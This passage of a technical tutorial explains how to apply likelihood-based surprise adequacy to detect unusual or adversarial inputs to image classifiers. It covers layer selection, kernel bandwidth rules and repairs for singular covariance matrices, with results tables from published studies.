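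The inversion may also be less well established than two published reports suggest. Kim and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the same figure, 37.96%, although it reports a slightly different accuracy for the MNIST network and a different split between training and test images. They probably reused the 2018 figure instead of measuring it again.

### Layer-by-layer results on photographs

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Kim and colleagues used a deeper network for it and obtained these AUCs for LSA:

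| Layer | BIM-A | BIM-B | C&W | FGSM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 1 | 61.59 | 63.30 | 74.01 | 72.91 | 76.85 |
| Activation 2 | 62.17 | 73.20 | 75.98 | 89.59 | 80.33 |
| Pooling 1 | 61.79 | 78.89 | 73.48 | 93.31 | 82.64 |
| Activation 3 | 62.69 | 76.93 | 79.02 | 86.75 | 80.33 |
| Activation 4 | 62.73 | 86.15 | 80.42 | 83.31 | 80.86 |
| Pooling 2 | 61.16 | 89.69 | 73.85 | 82.82 | 80.61 |
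| Activation 5 | 60.64 | 96.31 | 64.60 | 83.80 | 79.56 |
| Activation 6 | 51.90 | 99.74 | 60.40 | 63.85 | 66.99 |
| Pooling 3 | 51.86 | 99.77 | 56.21 | 63.46 | 67.62 |
| Activation 7 | 61.09 | 92.18 | 76.85 | 67.96 | 83.02 |
| Activation 8 (last hidden) | 52.66 | 99.60 | 62.15 | 59.28 | 73.26 |

Across the five attacks, four different layers give the best detection, and none of them is the last hidden layer. LSA detects FGSM best at the first pooling layer, with an AUC of 93.31%. At the third pooling layer, the AUC for FGSM falls to 63.46%, while the AUC for BIM-B peaks at 99.77%.

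A layer that detects one kind of novelty well can miss a closely related kind. The two versions of BIM change the image in the same way and differ only in when they stop. BIM-A stops just after the network's prediction changes, while BIM-B continues past that point. A tester who had only BIM-B examples would choose the third pooling layer and expect almost perfect detection, but the AUC for BIM-A at that layer is 51.86%, barely better than chance. BIM-B's extra steps probably drive the late activations to values that no training image produced, and BIM-A does not produce such extremes. FGSM spreads a pattern over the whole image, which may be why it stands out in early layers.

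The table does not isolate the effect of depth, because layers also differ in their number of neurons, which affects how well the density estimate works. To save computation, Kim and colleagues also raised the variance threshold for the last two activation layers from 0.00001 to 0.0001, which removed more neurons there than the usual setting would have. These differences could explain some of the last layers' weakness.

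On the same network, by contrast, DSA performed best at the last hidden layer for BIM-B, JSMA and C&W, with AUCs of 90% to 95%. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) also describes DSA as benefiting more than LSA from deeper layers. A layer that works well for one score may therefore work poorly for the other.

Using every layer at once does not remove the need to choose a layer. When Kim and colleagues computed DSA over all neurons on CIFAR-10, it reached 71.66% for BIM-B and 76.81% for FGSM, compared with 90.47% and 83.25% at the best single layers. The all-neuron version did slightly better than any single layer only for BIM-A.

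In 2023, Kim and colleagues extended the test to four image classifiers and to LSA, DSA and MDSA. The deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations (30%) of network, attack and score. This is probably still better than picking a layer at random, since one of the networks has more than 40 layers. The deepest layer is therefore a reasonable one to try, but a poor default. Fifteen of the 736 AUCs they computed were below 50%, so inversions are uncommon but not confined to one case.

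Published LSA results also use different layers, sometimes within one paper, so it is worth checking the layer before comparing figures. In 2018, Kim and colleagues used the sixth activation layer for CIFAR-10 in their first experiment, the third when measuring coverage and the fifth when choosing images for retraining. They state that they chose the coverage layer by hand.

### A procedure for selecting the layer

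The safest choice is a layer that works tolerably for every kind of novelty the tester can produce, even if it is not the best for any of them. The following steps find one:

1. Choose three to five candidate layers, including an early pooling layer, one or two from the middle and the last hidden layer. Leave out any layer whose trace is too long for the number of training inputs in the smallest class.
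2. Set aside ordinary inputs that the network did not see in training. Training inputs are unsuitable here because each has a bump of the density estimate centred on its own trace, which lowers its score.
3. Prepare several kinds of unusual input. For images, these could be noise, blur, altered contrast, pictures from a related dataset and at least two different attacks. Add inputs that the network is known to get wrong, if any are available, since detecting attacks is not the same as finding natural mistakes.
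4. For each layer and each kind of novelty, compute the AUC directly from LSA, always treating the higher score as the more novel. A fitted classifier might reverse the score and hide an inversion.
5. Record the lowest AUC for each layer, and choose the layer whose lowest value is highest.
6. Measure the final AUC on fresh inputs, including at least one kind of novelty that played no part in the choice.

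On MNIST, step 5 selects the first pooling layer, whose lowest AUC is 99.08%. On CIFAR-10, BIM-A gives the lowest AUC at every layer. The fourth activation layer has the highest of these values, 62.73%, but the third is almost equal at 62.69%. When layers are this close, the tester can compare their second-lowest AUCs, which here are 80.42% for the fourth layer and 76.93% for the third.

The choice of the fourth activation layer is fairly stable, since repeating step 5 with any one of the five attacks removed from the table selects the same layer. This layer falls 10 percentage points short of the best layer for FGSM and about 14 short for BIM-B, but it matches the best layer for BIM-A and C&W. All five attacks are adversarial, however, so the table has no data on how the layer would perform on fog or on a new type of camera.

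Step 6 is necessary because the chosen layer's AUC is partly due to luck. With 100 ordinary and 100 unusual inputs, the standard error of an AUC near 50% is about 4 percentage points, and with 1,000 of each it is about 1.3. The highest of several measured AUCs therefore tends to be an overestimate. Measuring the AUC again on fresh inputs of the same kinds corrects for this, but only a new kind of unusual input can test whether the layer also works on inputs the tester did not anticipate.

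Retraining the network may change which layer is best. Weiss and colleagues found in 2021 that surprise adequacy can be highly sensitive to randomness in training, even when the network's design and data stay the same. A tester who retrains regularly should repeat steps 4 and 5 each time, or run them on several trained copies of the network at the start and choose a layer that does well in all of them.

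## Choosing the bandwidth

After choosing a layer, the tester has to set the width of the bumps. The four training activations from the earlier example, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 4.0, show what happens when the bandwidth h is too small or too large. This table gives the LSA of five inputs at three bandwidths:

| Activation | h = 0.05 | h = 0.5 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a training value) | −0.69 | 0.82 | 2.56 |
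| 1.75 | 11.12 | 0.88 | 2.56 |
| 3.0 | 198.62 | 2.88 | 2.57 |
| 4.2 | 7.31 | 1.69 | 2.64 |
| 6.0 | 799.31 | 9.61 | 2.84 |

The narrow kernel gives a high novelty score to every input outside the training set. The activation 1.75, midway between two training values, scores almost 12 points more than the training value 1.5. The wide kernel barely separates new inputs from training values, so even 6.0, well beyond the training maximum, scores only 0.28 more than 1.5.

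The bandwidth also changes the ranking, and therefore the AUC. At h = 0.05, the ranking follows the distance to the nearest training value, so 4.2 looks more familiar than 1.75. At h = 5, 3.0 looks more familiar than 4.2, although 3.0 lies in a gap and 4.2 is right beside a training value. This happens because the wide kernel smooths over the gap and 3.0 is closer to the training mean.

### Where Scott's and Silverman's rules come from

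A wide kernel flattens the peaks of the density and fills in its gaps, whichever training inputs are in the sample. This systematic error is called bias. A narrow kernel has little bias, but it puts a separate peak at each training value, so another training sample would give a noticeably different estimate. This instability is called variance.

For a single neuron and Gaussian bumps, the online textbook section *Bandwidth selection* gives the expected squared error, added up over all possible activations, as approximately

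¼ · R · h⁴ + 1 / (2√π · n · h)

where n is the number of training inputs and R measures how sharply the true density curves. The h⁴ term is the squared bias and the other term is the variance. The sum is smallest at

h = (1 / (2√π · R · n))^(1/5)

At this width the variance term is four times the squared bias. Halving the width therefore multiplies the total error by about 1.6, and doubling it multiplies the error by 3.6.

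The tester can't use this formula directly, because R depends on the unknown density. The rules of thumb therefore assume that the data are Gaussian. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, R is 3/(8√π σ⁵), and the best width becomes 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/5).

With d neurons, a kernel of width h fills a volume proportional to h^d, so the variance term is proportional to 1/(n · h^d). Balancing it against the squared-bias term, which is proportional to h⁴, gives a width proportional to Scott's factor, n^(−1/(d+4)). SciPy's version of Silverman's factor multiplies this by the constant from the Gaussian calculation, (4/(d+2))^(1/(d+4)), which is 1.06 for one neuron, 1 for two and slightly below 1 for more. SciPy uses Scott's factor by default, according to its test code, mirrored as *test kdeoth*. Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule in all their 2018 experiments.

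"Silverman's rule" can also mean a different formula. *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score* (2026) gives it for one variable as

h = 0.9 · min(standard deviation, IQR / 1.34) · n^(−1/5)

where IQR is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The minimum protects the width against outliers, but it can fail badly on network activations.

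### Why ReLU activations break the Gaussian assumption

Many networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each neuron, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron that responds to a rare feature is then exactly zero for most inputs and has a long tail of positive values for the rest.

Suppose a neuron is zero for 4,000 of the 5,000 training inputs in a class, and its other 1,000 activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The standard deviation over all 5,000 is 1.2, so Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.22, which is too wide near zero. The kernels centered on the zeros contribute about two-thirds as much density at a weak activation of 0.2 as they do at zero, even though 80% of the training inputs are at exactly zero and fewer than 4% are between 0 and 0.4.

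The same width is too narrow in the tail. The largest training activation is on average 2 units, or about nine bandwidths, above the second largest. An input in the middle of this gap gets almost no density from the kernels on either side, although its activation is within the training range.

When a neuron's 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, the formula with the interquartile range returns a bandwidth of zero. Averaging a convolutional channel makes exact zeros rarer, since the average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position. A tester can also record the values before the ReLU, which don't pile up at zero.

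Even with Gaussian activations, the rules optimise a different quantity from the one LSA uses. Suppose the true density at some point is 0.000001 and the estimate is a thousand times smaller. The squared error is negligible, but LSA is 6.9 too high. LSA depends most on the tails of the density, which hardly affect the choice of width under either rule.

### What the rules give in a wide layer

Both factors multiply the spread of the training traces, so a factor of 0.5 means bumps half as wide as the class in every direction. For a class with 5,000 traces, the factors are:

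| Neurons in the trace | Scott's factor | Silverman's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 2,048 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In a wide layer, each bump is therefore about as wide as the whole class, and LSA ranks inputs largely by their distance from the class mean. The estimated density also has approximately (1 + s²) times the variance of the traces in any direction, where s is the factor. With 128 neurons, the density is 37% wider than the class.

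With 128 neurons, more training data makes little difference to the bandwidth. Increasing the number of traces from 5,000 to 50,000 lowers Scott's factor only from 0.94 to 0.92. Class size matters more for short traces. With ten neurons, the factor is 0.54 for a class of 5,000 inputs and 0.72 for a class of 100, so a rare class has wider kernels relative to its spread than a common one.

### The 2021 experiment with 100 retrained networks

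In 2021, Weiss and colleagues tested whether a different bandwidth would make LSA's AUC more stable when they retrained the same network. They trained one small MNIST classifier 100 times, made adversarial versions of the test images with FGSM, and computed the AUC for each trained copy at a range of bandwidths.

The bandwidth strongly affected both the AUC and how much it varied between copies, as measured by the interquartile range of the 100 AUCs. Scott's and Silverman's rules both gave good detection with little variation. With Scott's rule, the default, the AUC averaged 0.92.

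This is good evidence against choosing a bandwidth arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that the rules are the best choice. The two factors differ by less than 8% at every size in the table above, so their similar results are little more than one finding. Weiss and colleagues varied the bandwidth only for one kind of attack on one clean dataset, and tested corrupted images only at the default bandwidth. A tester can reasonably start from Scott's rule on a similar small network, but needs to check it on a larger one or on other kinds of novelty.

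### Likelihood and squared error as criteria

The 2017 detector by Feinman and colleagues uses a single bandwidth. They wrote that the bandwidth is usually chosen to maximize the likelihood of the training data, and that a larger training set allows a narrower kernel. Their paper does not list the widths they used. Their kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²), omits the usual 2 in the denominator, so σ = 1 in their formula corresponds to h ≈ 0.71 here.

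To use likelihood, the tester has to leave out each training trace when computing the density at its own position. Otherwise the narrowest kernel always wins, because every trace sits at the peak of its own bump. The leave-one-out criterion is

ℓ(h) = Σᵢ log f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the density estimate without training trace i. The tester computes ℓ for a range of widths and keeps the one with the highest value. With many neurons, it is simplest to keep the covariance matrix C and search only for the multiplier s in H = s²C. The scaled distances between traces then need computing only once, since changing s divides them all by the same number.

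Because this criterion uses the logarithm of the density, it is closer to LSA than squared error is. It is also sensitive to isolated traces. For the activations 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the best width is about 0.6. Adding the value 4.0 raises it to about 1.5, because a narrow kernel would give that value a very low density. Duplicated training images favour small widths instead, because each copy gets a high density from the other however narrow the kernel is.

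Least-squares cross-validation applies the same idea to the squared error. *Bandwidth selection* warns that its criterion can have several local minima, so an automatic search may stop at the wrong one. On one sample of 100 Gaussian values, R's default search returned a width of 0.45 with a warning, while a search over a wider interval returned 0.55. Many exact ties cause a worse problem. For the ReLU neuron above, the criterion keeps falling as the width approaches zero, so the search returns the smallest width the tester allows.

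Likelihood can also select a poor bandwidth when the density is only used to estimate another quantity. In *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026) studied calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. They used a kernel estimate to average the correct labels of inputs with similar predicted probabilities. Leave-one-out likelihood selected kernels so narrow that each average depended on very few labels, and the noise in those labels made the calibration error look larger than it was.

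One proposed method is to choose the width so that the prediction error implied by the kernel estimate matches the observed error. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average mistake in the estimated calibration error was 0.0115 when the width was chosen by likelihood and 0.0007 with this method. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the reference value was computed by applying it to a larger pool of data. However, it also did better than likelihood on synthetic data, where the true error was known.

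The failure only partly carries over to LSA. LSA doesn't average labels, so it has no label noise to treat as signal, and Zhou and colleagues consider likelihood effective for general density estimation. They also used a different kernel and worked with class probabilities rather than hidden activations. But a tester has a similar mismatch of aims, because the bandwidth that best describes the training traces may not be the one that best separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

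### Tuning for detection, and widths that vary

A tester can instead compute the AUC at several bandwidths on held-out ordinary and unusual inputs and pick the bandwidth with the highest AUC. This is the only method here that directly measures how well the score separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones, but, as with the choice of layer, the result depends on which unusual inputs the tester supplies.

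Another approach varies the width from place to place. A simple version sets each training trace's width to the distance to its nearest neighbour. In the four-value example, the bumps at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 keep a width of 0.5, while the isolated value 4.0 gets a width of 2.0. The LSA of an input at 6.0 then falls from 9.61 to 3.50.

Varying widths suit a long tail of legitimate activations, but they also give a mislabelled or corrupted training image a wide kernel, which makes unusual inputs near it seem less novel. Exact ties give a width of zero, so the tester has to set a minimum. The LSA experiments of 2018 and 2021 used a global rule, so their AUCs provide no evidence about varying widths.

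*A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* (2026) describes a kernel for data between 0 and 1. The kernel's shape changes with position, which adapts the smoothing without a separate width for each point, but the tester still has to choose one global bandwidth. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they would need rescaling to that range first.

If the traces form several clusters within a class, the tester can replace the kernel estimate with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of a few fitted bell curves. Weiss and Tonella included this variant, MLSA, in their 2022 study. MLSA has no bandwidth, but the tester has to choose the number of curves.

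| Method | What it optimises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's or Silverman's rule | Expected squared error for Gaussian data | Activations are often far from Gaussian |
| Leave-one-out likelihood | Log-density of training traces left out one at a time | Isolated traces and duplicates distort the width |
| Least-squares cross-validation | Estimated squared error without the Gaussian assumption | Local minima, and a width near zero if there are many ties |
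| Tuning on unusual inputs | Detection of the supplied kinds of novelty | May not work for other kinds |
| Width set by the nearest neighbour | Nothing directly; it adapts to local spacing | Bad training inputs get wide bumps |

### A sequence of checks

For most testers, the sensible course is to start with Scott's factor and tune it only if the ranking turns out to be sensitive to it:

1. Plot the training activations of several neurons in each class, and count the exact zeros. If there are many, try the values before the ReLU.
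2. Fit the estimates with Scott's factor and note its value for each class. A value above about 0.9 means that the bumps are nearly as wide as the class.
3. Score a pool of held-out inputs, ordinary and unusual, at half, one and two times Scott's factor. SciPy accepts a number in place of a rule and uses it as the multiplier s.
4. Compare the rankings, not the scores, because changing the width shifts every score. If the same inputs make up most of the top 100 at all three settings, keep Scott's factor.
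5. If the rankings differ, try a wider range of multipliers and choose among them as for layers, by the highest worst-case AUC.
6. Apply any change of multiplier to all classes equally. With 64 neurons, doubling the width for one class alone adds 44 points to its scores through the determinant of H, before the kernel heights change at all.
7. Confirm the result on fresh inputs, especially after tuning both the layer and the width, since five of each give 25 combinations to choose from.

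If the kernel is too narrow, ordinary held-out inputs get very high scores, and removing a random tenth of the training traces noticeably changes the ranking. For most inputs, nearly all the density also comes from the single nearest trace, but this sign is useful only for short traces, because with more than a hundred neurons it can appear even at the bandwidth given by Scott's rule.

If the kernel is too wide, ordinary and unusual inputs get almost the same scores, and inputs in a gap between two clusters look as familiar as those inside a cluster. Widening the kernel further barely changes the ranking, while narrowing it raises the AUC for inputs in these gaps.

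## Repairing a covariance matrix that cannot be inverted

Scott's rule and its alternatives set only the multiplier s in H = s²C. If the covariance matrix C has no inverse, neither does H, whatever the value of s.

The kernel uses H twice. The exponent contains the inverse of H, so a departure of 1 counts a hundred times as much in a direction where the training traces have a variance of 0.01 as in one where they have a variance of 1. If the traces do not vary at all in some direction, the calculation divides by zero. The factor in front of the exponential contains the determinant |H|, which is the product of the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. If one of these variances is zero, the determinant is zero, which makes H singular and the factor infinite.

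A class can produce a singular matrix in three ways:

- A neuron has the same activation for every training input in the class.
- A neuron is a linear combination of other neurons, such as their sum.
- The class has no more traces than neurons. The deviations of n traces from their mean add up to zero, so they cover at most n − 1 independent directions, and d neurons need at least d + 1 traces.

The four traces (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2) gave an invertible matrix with a variance of 4/3 for each neuron. If we add a third neuron that always has the value 5, the matrix gains a row of zeros and can no longer be inverted. Any variance threshold removes this neuron, because its variance is zero.

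Now let the third neuron equal the sum of the first two instead. The traces become (0,0,0), (2,0,2), (0,2,2) and (2,2,4). The new neuron has a variance of 8/3, twice that of the others, so it passes the threshold easily. But the covariance matrix is

C = (4/3) × [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 1 2]

where semicolons separate the rows. The third row is the sum of the first two, so the determinant is zero. Geometrically, the four traces lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space and have no spread perpendicular to it.

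Exact relations of this kind occur in real networks. Class probabilities always add up to 1. Layer normalisation, a step in many transformers, subtracts the mean from each vector, so any one component can be calculated from the others. Before its ReLU, a layer of 128 neurons with 64 inputs can vary in at most 64 independent directions. Recording the values before the ReLU avoids large numbers of exact zeros, but it guarantees a singular covariance matrix in such a layer.

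### How the failure shows

The program's output depends on the software version as well as the data. In the SciPy source file that Kern (2004) wrote and others have since revised, the program first compares the number of neurons with the number of traces. If there are more neurons, it stops with an error message that suggests transposing the array. A class with as many traces as neurons passes this check, although its covariance matrix is still singular.

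The program then attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose and requires the variance left at each step to be positive. If the factorisation fails, the program reports an error with the message that the data appear to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Older versions of *kde.py* could fail less clearly. An early copy in the source archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, divides by the square root of the determinant. If the determinant rounds to zero, the density becomes infinite and LSA becomes minus infinity, so the input looks as familiar as possible. If rounding makes the determinant slightly negative, the square root and the score are undefined. Another old version in the same archive multiplies each displacement by a stored inverse. An inaccurate inverse can produce negative squared distances, which lead to enormous densities.

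| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Error about more dimensions than samples | Too few traces, or an array that needs transposing |
| Linear-algebra error about a subspace | A constant neuron, an exact relation, or equal numbers of traces and neurons |
| Infinite or undefined scores | A determinant or inverse that an older program computed from a singular matrix |
| Very large scores and no error | A matrix that is almost singular |

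The last symptom is the hardest to notice. Networks usually store activations to about seven significant digits, so a neuron that should equal the sum of two others differs from that sum by rounding errors of roughly 10⁻⁷. These errors make the variance perpendicular to the sheet tiny but positive, so the factorisation succeeds. An input that breaks the relation by 0.001 then lies 10,000 standard deviations away and gets an LSA above 50 million. For inputs that satisfy the relation, the same term adds noise that depends on how the computer rounded their activations.

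Having barely enough traces to invert the matrix also inflates the scores. For Gaussian traces, estimating the inverse from n traces of d neurons multiplies the average squared distance of new, ordinary inputs from the class mean by about (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). With 64 neurons, the factor is 17 for 70 traces, 1.8 for 150 and 1.15 for 500. This inflation does not appear in the training traces, so the tester has to check for it on held-out inputs.

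### Two published failures, explained by counting

In their 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues computed LSA from random samples of the training data to save time, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full data. A 10% sample of CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, gave undefined results. The sample provides only about 50 traces per class, but the layer has 64 neurons, so inverting the covariance matrix requires at least 65.

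LSA worked with a 30% sample, which left about 150 traces per class, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the full-data ranking (1 means identical order). The 10% samples caused no failure on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because they still left about 500 traces per class for at most 128 neurons.

MDSA also uses a covariance matrix, but it did return scores for the 10% sample of CIFAR-100. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.64 with the full-data ranking, compared with 0.96 for the 30% sample, so a program that runs without an error may still return a poor ranking.

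The failure on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is probably similar. LSA failed with a 10% sample, or about 128 images per class, but worked with a 30% sample, or about 384 per class, where the correlation was 0.92. Kim and colleagues used one of the last activation layers of InceptionV3 but did not state its width. In the standard design, every convolution in the final block has at least 192 channels, so 128 traces would be too few. However, their variance threshold removed an unknown number of neurons, and 128 traces would be enough if no more than 127 remained.

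LSA also failed on ImageNet, where Kim and colleagues state in a footnote that it was impossible with the default threshold of 10⁻⁵. The likely cause is neurons that are nearly constant within a class or nearly dependent on one another. A shortage of images cannot explain the failure, because the full training set has about 1,281 images per class, more than enough for any layer in that block. The calculation needs 1,000 separate fits, and it stops if even one class has a covariance matrix that cannot be inverted.

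### What the variance threshold does to detection

The same 2023 paper tests how the variance threshold affects the detection of attacks. These are the AUCs for LSA at the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, as percentages:

| Threshold | Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4 | 83.78 | 57.15 | 73.41 | 76.54 | 61.47 |
| 10⁻³ | 70 | 91.57 | 80.49 | 90.59 | 95.97 | 61.64 |
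| 10⁻⁴ | 111 | 90.13 | 78.48 | 86.21 | 95.78 | 64.45 |
| 10⁻⁵ (default) | 120 | 90.15 | 78.30 | 85.93 | 95.77 | 33.64 |
| None | 128 | 89.86 | 78.89 | 85.43 | 95.74 | 68.88 |

For the four attacks other than C&W, using a threshold of 10⁻³ instead of none changes the AUC by at most about 5 percentage points. Keeping only four neurons lowers all four AUCs considerably. A threshold of 10⁻¹ removes every neuron.

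In the C&W column, the AUC is 33.64% at the default and 68.88% with no threshold, although the two settings differ by only eight neurons. Taken at face value, the default makes a moderately useful detector worse than chance.

The jump may instead come from the logistic regressions used to compute these AUCs, which can reverse the scores and so turn an AUC of 31% into one of 69%. If this happened in every row except the default, we can recover the AUCs of LSA itself by subtracting the other four C&W values from 100. The five AUCs would then be 38.53, 38.36, 35.55, 33.64 and 31.12, falling steadily and without a jump as more neurons are kept.

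The regressions could easily have produced either result. For the layer comparison in the same paper, Kim and colleagues fitted each regression to 1% of the images, which on MNIST means about 100 originals and 100 attacked images. Only the raw scores could settle the question. If the explanation is right, LSA at this layer ranks C&W images as more familiar than ordinary ones at every threshold, so removing the threshold would not help. The 33.64% in the default row also makes the inversion more credible, because it was measured separately from the 37.96% published in 2018.

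The results give little support for a default threshold of 10⁻⁵. LSA ran without any threshold on all four networks in this experiment, so the default was unnecessary there, and on ImageNet it was too low to prevent failure. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a threshold of 10⁻³ gave LSA its highest AUC in 7 of 10 combinations of network and attack. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where this threshold kept 71 of 128 neurons and raised the AUC for FGSM from 60.65% to 70.58%. On the other two networks, it removed no neurons.

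The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies every variance by 100, so a neuron that fell below the threshold may pass it, although the network behaves the same. A threshold relative to the layer's typical variance, such as one thousandth of the median, avoids this. With either threshold, the tester should report the number of surviving neurons alongside the results.

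### What a discarded neuron might have shown

In 2018, Kim and colleagues justified the threshold by writing that low-variance neurons "will not contribute much information to KDE". That is true for describing the training data, but these neurons can contribute a lot of information for detecting novelty, because the inverse covariance matrix gives the most weight to the directions in which the training traces vary least.

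Before fitting, the tester deletes the neuron that responds to trucks but is inactive for every cat. If the network classifies an image as a cat and this neuron is strongly active, something is probably wrong, but the score no longer includes one of the best clues to the mistake. The tester is most likely to delete neurons that respond to some classes and are inactive for others. With more classes, the tester deletes more neurons, since a neuron has to vary within every class to be kept.

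Nearly constant neurons raise the same issue. Suppose a neuron's activations within a class have a standard deviation of 0.001, so their variance of 10⁻⁶ is below the default threshold. A test input that shifts the neuron's activation by 0.1 shifts it by 100 standard deviations. If there are 5,000 traces and 128 neurons, and this neuron is uncorrelated with the others, that shift alone would add more than 5,000 to LSA, while removing the neuron would eliminate the increase.

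There are also good reasons to remove such neurons. A very small variance may reflect rounding errors or a class with few examples. The neurons' activations on ordinary new inputs will then often vary more than the estimate implies, and those inputs will wrongly score as novel. The tester therefore wants to limit the weight of these neurons without ignoring them.

A simple precaution is to monitor the discarded neurons separately from the density. For each class, the detector can store the range of each discarded neuron's activations over the training inputs, then flag any test input that falls outside that range by more than a set margin. The margin can be chosen using ordinary held-out inputs.

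### Comparing the repairs

The sum neuron example shows what each repair distorts. The input (1,1,2) lies in the middle of the training traces. The input (5,1,6) is far from them but satisfies the relation, since 5 + 1 = 6. The input (1,1,3) violates the relation, although each of its three values is within the training range. The table gives each input's LSA after each repair. These values can be compared only within a row.

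| Repair | (1,1,2) | (5,1,6) | (1,1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the third neuron | 2.85 | 8.31 | 2.85 |
| Keep the first neuron and the third, which has the highest variance | 2.85 | 8.31 | 2.86 |
| Keep two principal components | 3.40 | 8.86 | 3.38 |
| Add 0.01 to the diagonal of C | 1.81 | 6.94 | 26.57 |
| Add 0.000001 to the diagonal of C | −2.79 | 2.36 | 247,663 |
| Shrink C by 10% | 3.25 | 8.45 | 4.63 |
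| Use only the diagonal of C | 4.46 | 10.98 | 4.59 |
| Use a single width of 1 | 4.32 | 11.14 | 4.54 |

**Fewer neurons.** The implementation by Weiss and Tonella can keep only a chosen number of neurons with the highest variance, so the tester can set the trace length below the number of traces in the smallest class. But variance does not measure dependence, so two identical neurons with high variance would both be kept, and the matrix would still be singular. In the table, deleting a neuron makes the matrix invertible but completely or almost completely hides the broken relation.

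**Principal components** are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, and the tester replaces the neurons' values with the traces' positions along these directions. SciPy's documentation recommends this or another form of dimension reduction for data in a lower-dimensional subspace. It removes exact relations without the tester having to find the neurons responsible. However, it also removes the only direction in which (1,1,3) is unusual, and this input even scores slightly lower than the middle one.

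The tester can recover the lost information by measuring how far each trace lies from the retained directions. In the example, this distance is 0 for every training trace and 0.58 for (1,1,3). If the tester reports the distance as a second score and compares it with the distances of ordinary held-out inputs, they can still detect an input that breaks a relation that held in the training traces. For LSA, every class should keep the same number of components, because densities in different numbers of dimensions are not comparable.

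Adding a small constant ε to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix gives every direction a variance of at least ε. An input that violates a linear relation among the training activations still gets a higher score, but how much higher depends on ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the score of (1,1,3) from about 27 to about 248,000. Weiss and Tonella choose a small ε automatically, to disturb the scores as little as possible. If ε differs between classes, their scores also shift relative to each other. Each direction without variance adds ½ log ε to LSA, so with ten such directions, a class with an ε of 10⁻⁶ would score 23 points lower than one with 10⁻⁴.

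**Shrinkage** replaces C with (1 − λ)C + λvI, where v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Like the previous method, it adds a constant to the diagonal, but this constant scales with the variance of the activations. The Ledoit–Wolf formula, available in scikit-learn, estimates λ from the data. With λ = 0.1 in the example, (1,1,3) scores higher than the middle input, but not so high that it dominates the other scores. However, shrinkage weakens genuine correlations and makes narrow directions look wider than they are.

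A diagonal bandwidth matrix uses only the variances, so it avoids every problem with dependent neurons and needs few traces, but a constant neuron still causes a division by zero. Using the same bandwidth for every neuron avoids that too. Both options ignore correlations, so in the example they barely distinguish (1,1,3) from the middle input.

The best repair depends on why the matrix cannot be inverted. If some neurons are constant, deleting them and checking their range separately is enough. If neurons are exactly related, projecting onto the principal components and using the distance from their subspace as a second score loses the least information. If a class has too few traces, collecting more is the best remedy, and shrinkage is the next best. Adding a tiny ε to the diagonal is wrong in this case. Fifty traces have no variance in at least 15 of 64 directions, but ordinary new inputs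 do vary in those directions, so almost all of them would get extreme scores.

A tester with many small classes can also pool the covariance by subtracting each class's mean from its traces, computing one matrix from all the deviations, and using it for every class. With the 10% sample of CIFAR-100, that matrix would be computed from about 5,000 traces instead of 50. Pooling assumes that the classes have similar covariances, and the matrix still can't be inverted if the same linear relation among activations holds in every class.

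SciPy's estimator always computes its own covariance matrix, so a tester who has modified the matrix has to transform the traces and use scikit-learn's estimator instead. The tester factors the repaired matrix as C = LLᵀ, multiplies every trace by L⁻¹, and sets the width to Scott's factor. The tester then adds the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries to each negative log-density, so that the values are comparable across classes.

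### When the fit still fails

After a failed fit, the dnn-tip library returns a score of 0. Weiss and Tonella call this failing gracefully, since a long experiment can continue, but it is risky in testing because the score can make an input look ordinary.

Each class has one fit, so if that fit fails, every input that the network assigns to the class gets the same score of 0. The whole class can then drop to the bottom of the ranking, and the tester may never label any of its inputs. Fits for small classes fail most easily, and the network has often had the least training on those classes.

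A tester concerned with safety should treat a failed fit as missing information:

1. After fitting, record for each class the number of traces, the number of neurons and the smallest variance in any direction. Stop if a class fails.
2. Replace the fallback value with an explicit "not scored" marker.
3. Keep unscored inputs out of the ranking and label a random sample of them straight away. If the score controls a running system, send them to a person or to a safe fallback.
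4. Repair the fit according to its cause, and refit all the classes with the same method so that their scores stay comparable.
5. Score ordinary held-out inputs again. If one class gets far higher scores than the others, its matrix is probably still close to singular.

The documentation of dnn-tip suggests MDSA as a numerically stable alternative, but MDSA can still miss a broken relation. The library uses scikit-learn's covariance estimator, which by default uses a pseudo-inverse, an inverse that ignores directions without variance. With the matrix above, the calculation runs without an error and gives an MDSA of 3.46 for (5,1,6) but only 0.41 for (1,1,3), so (1,1,3) looks almost ordinary even though it breaks the relation.

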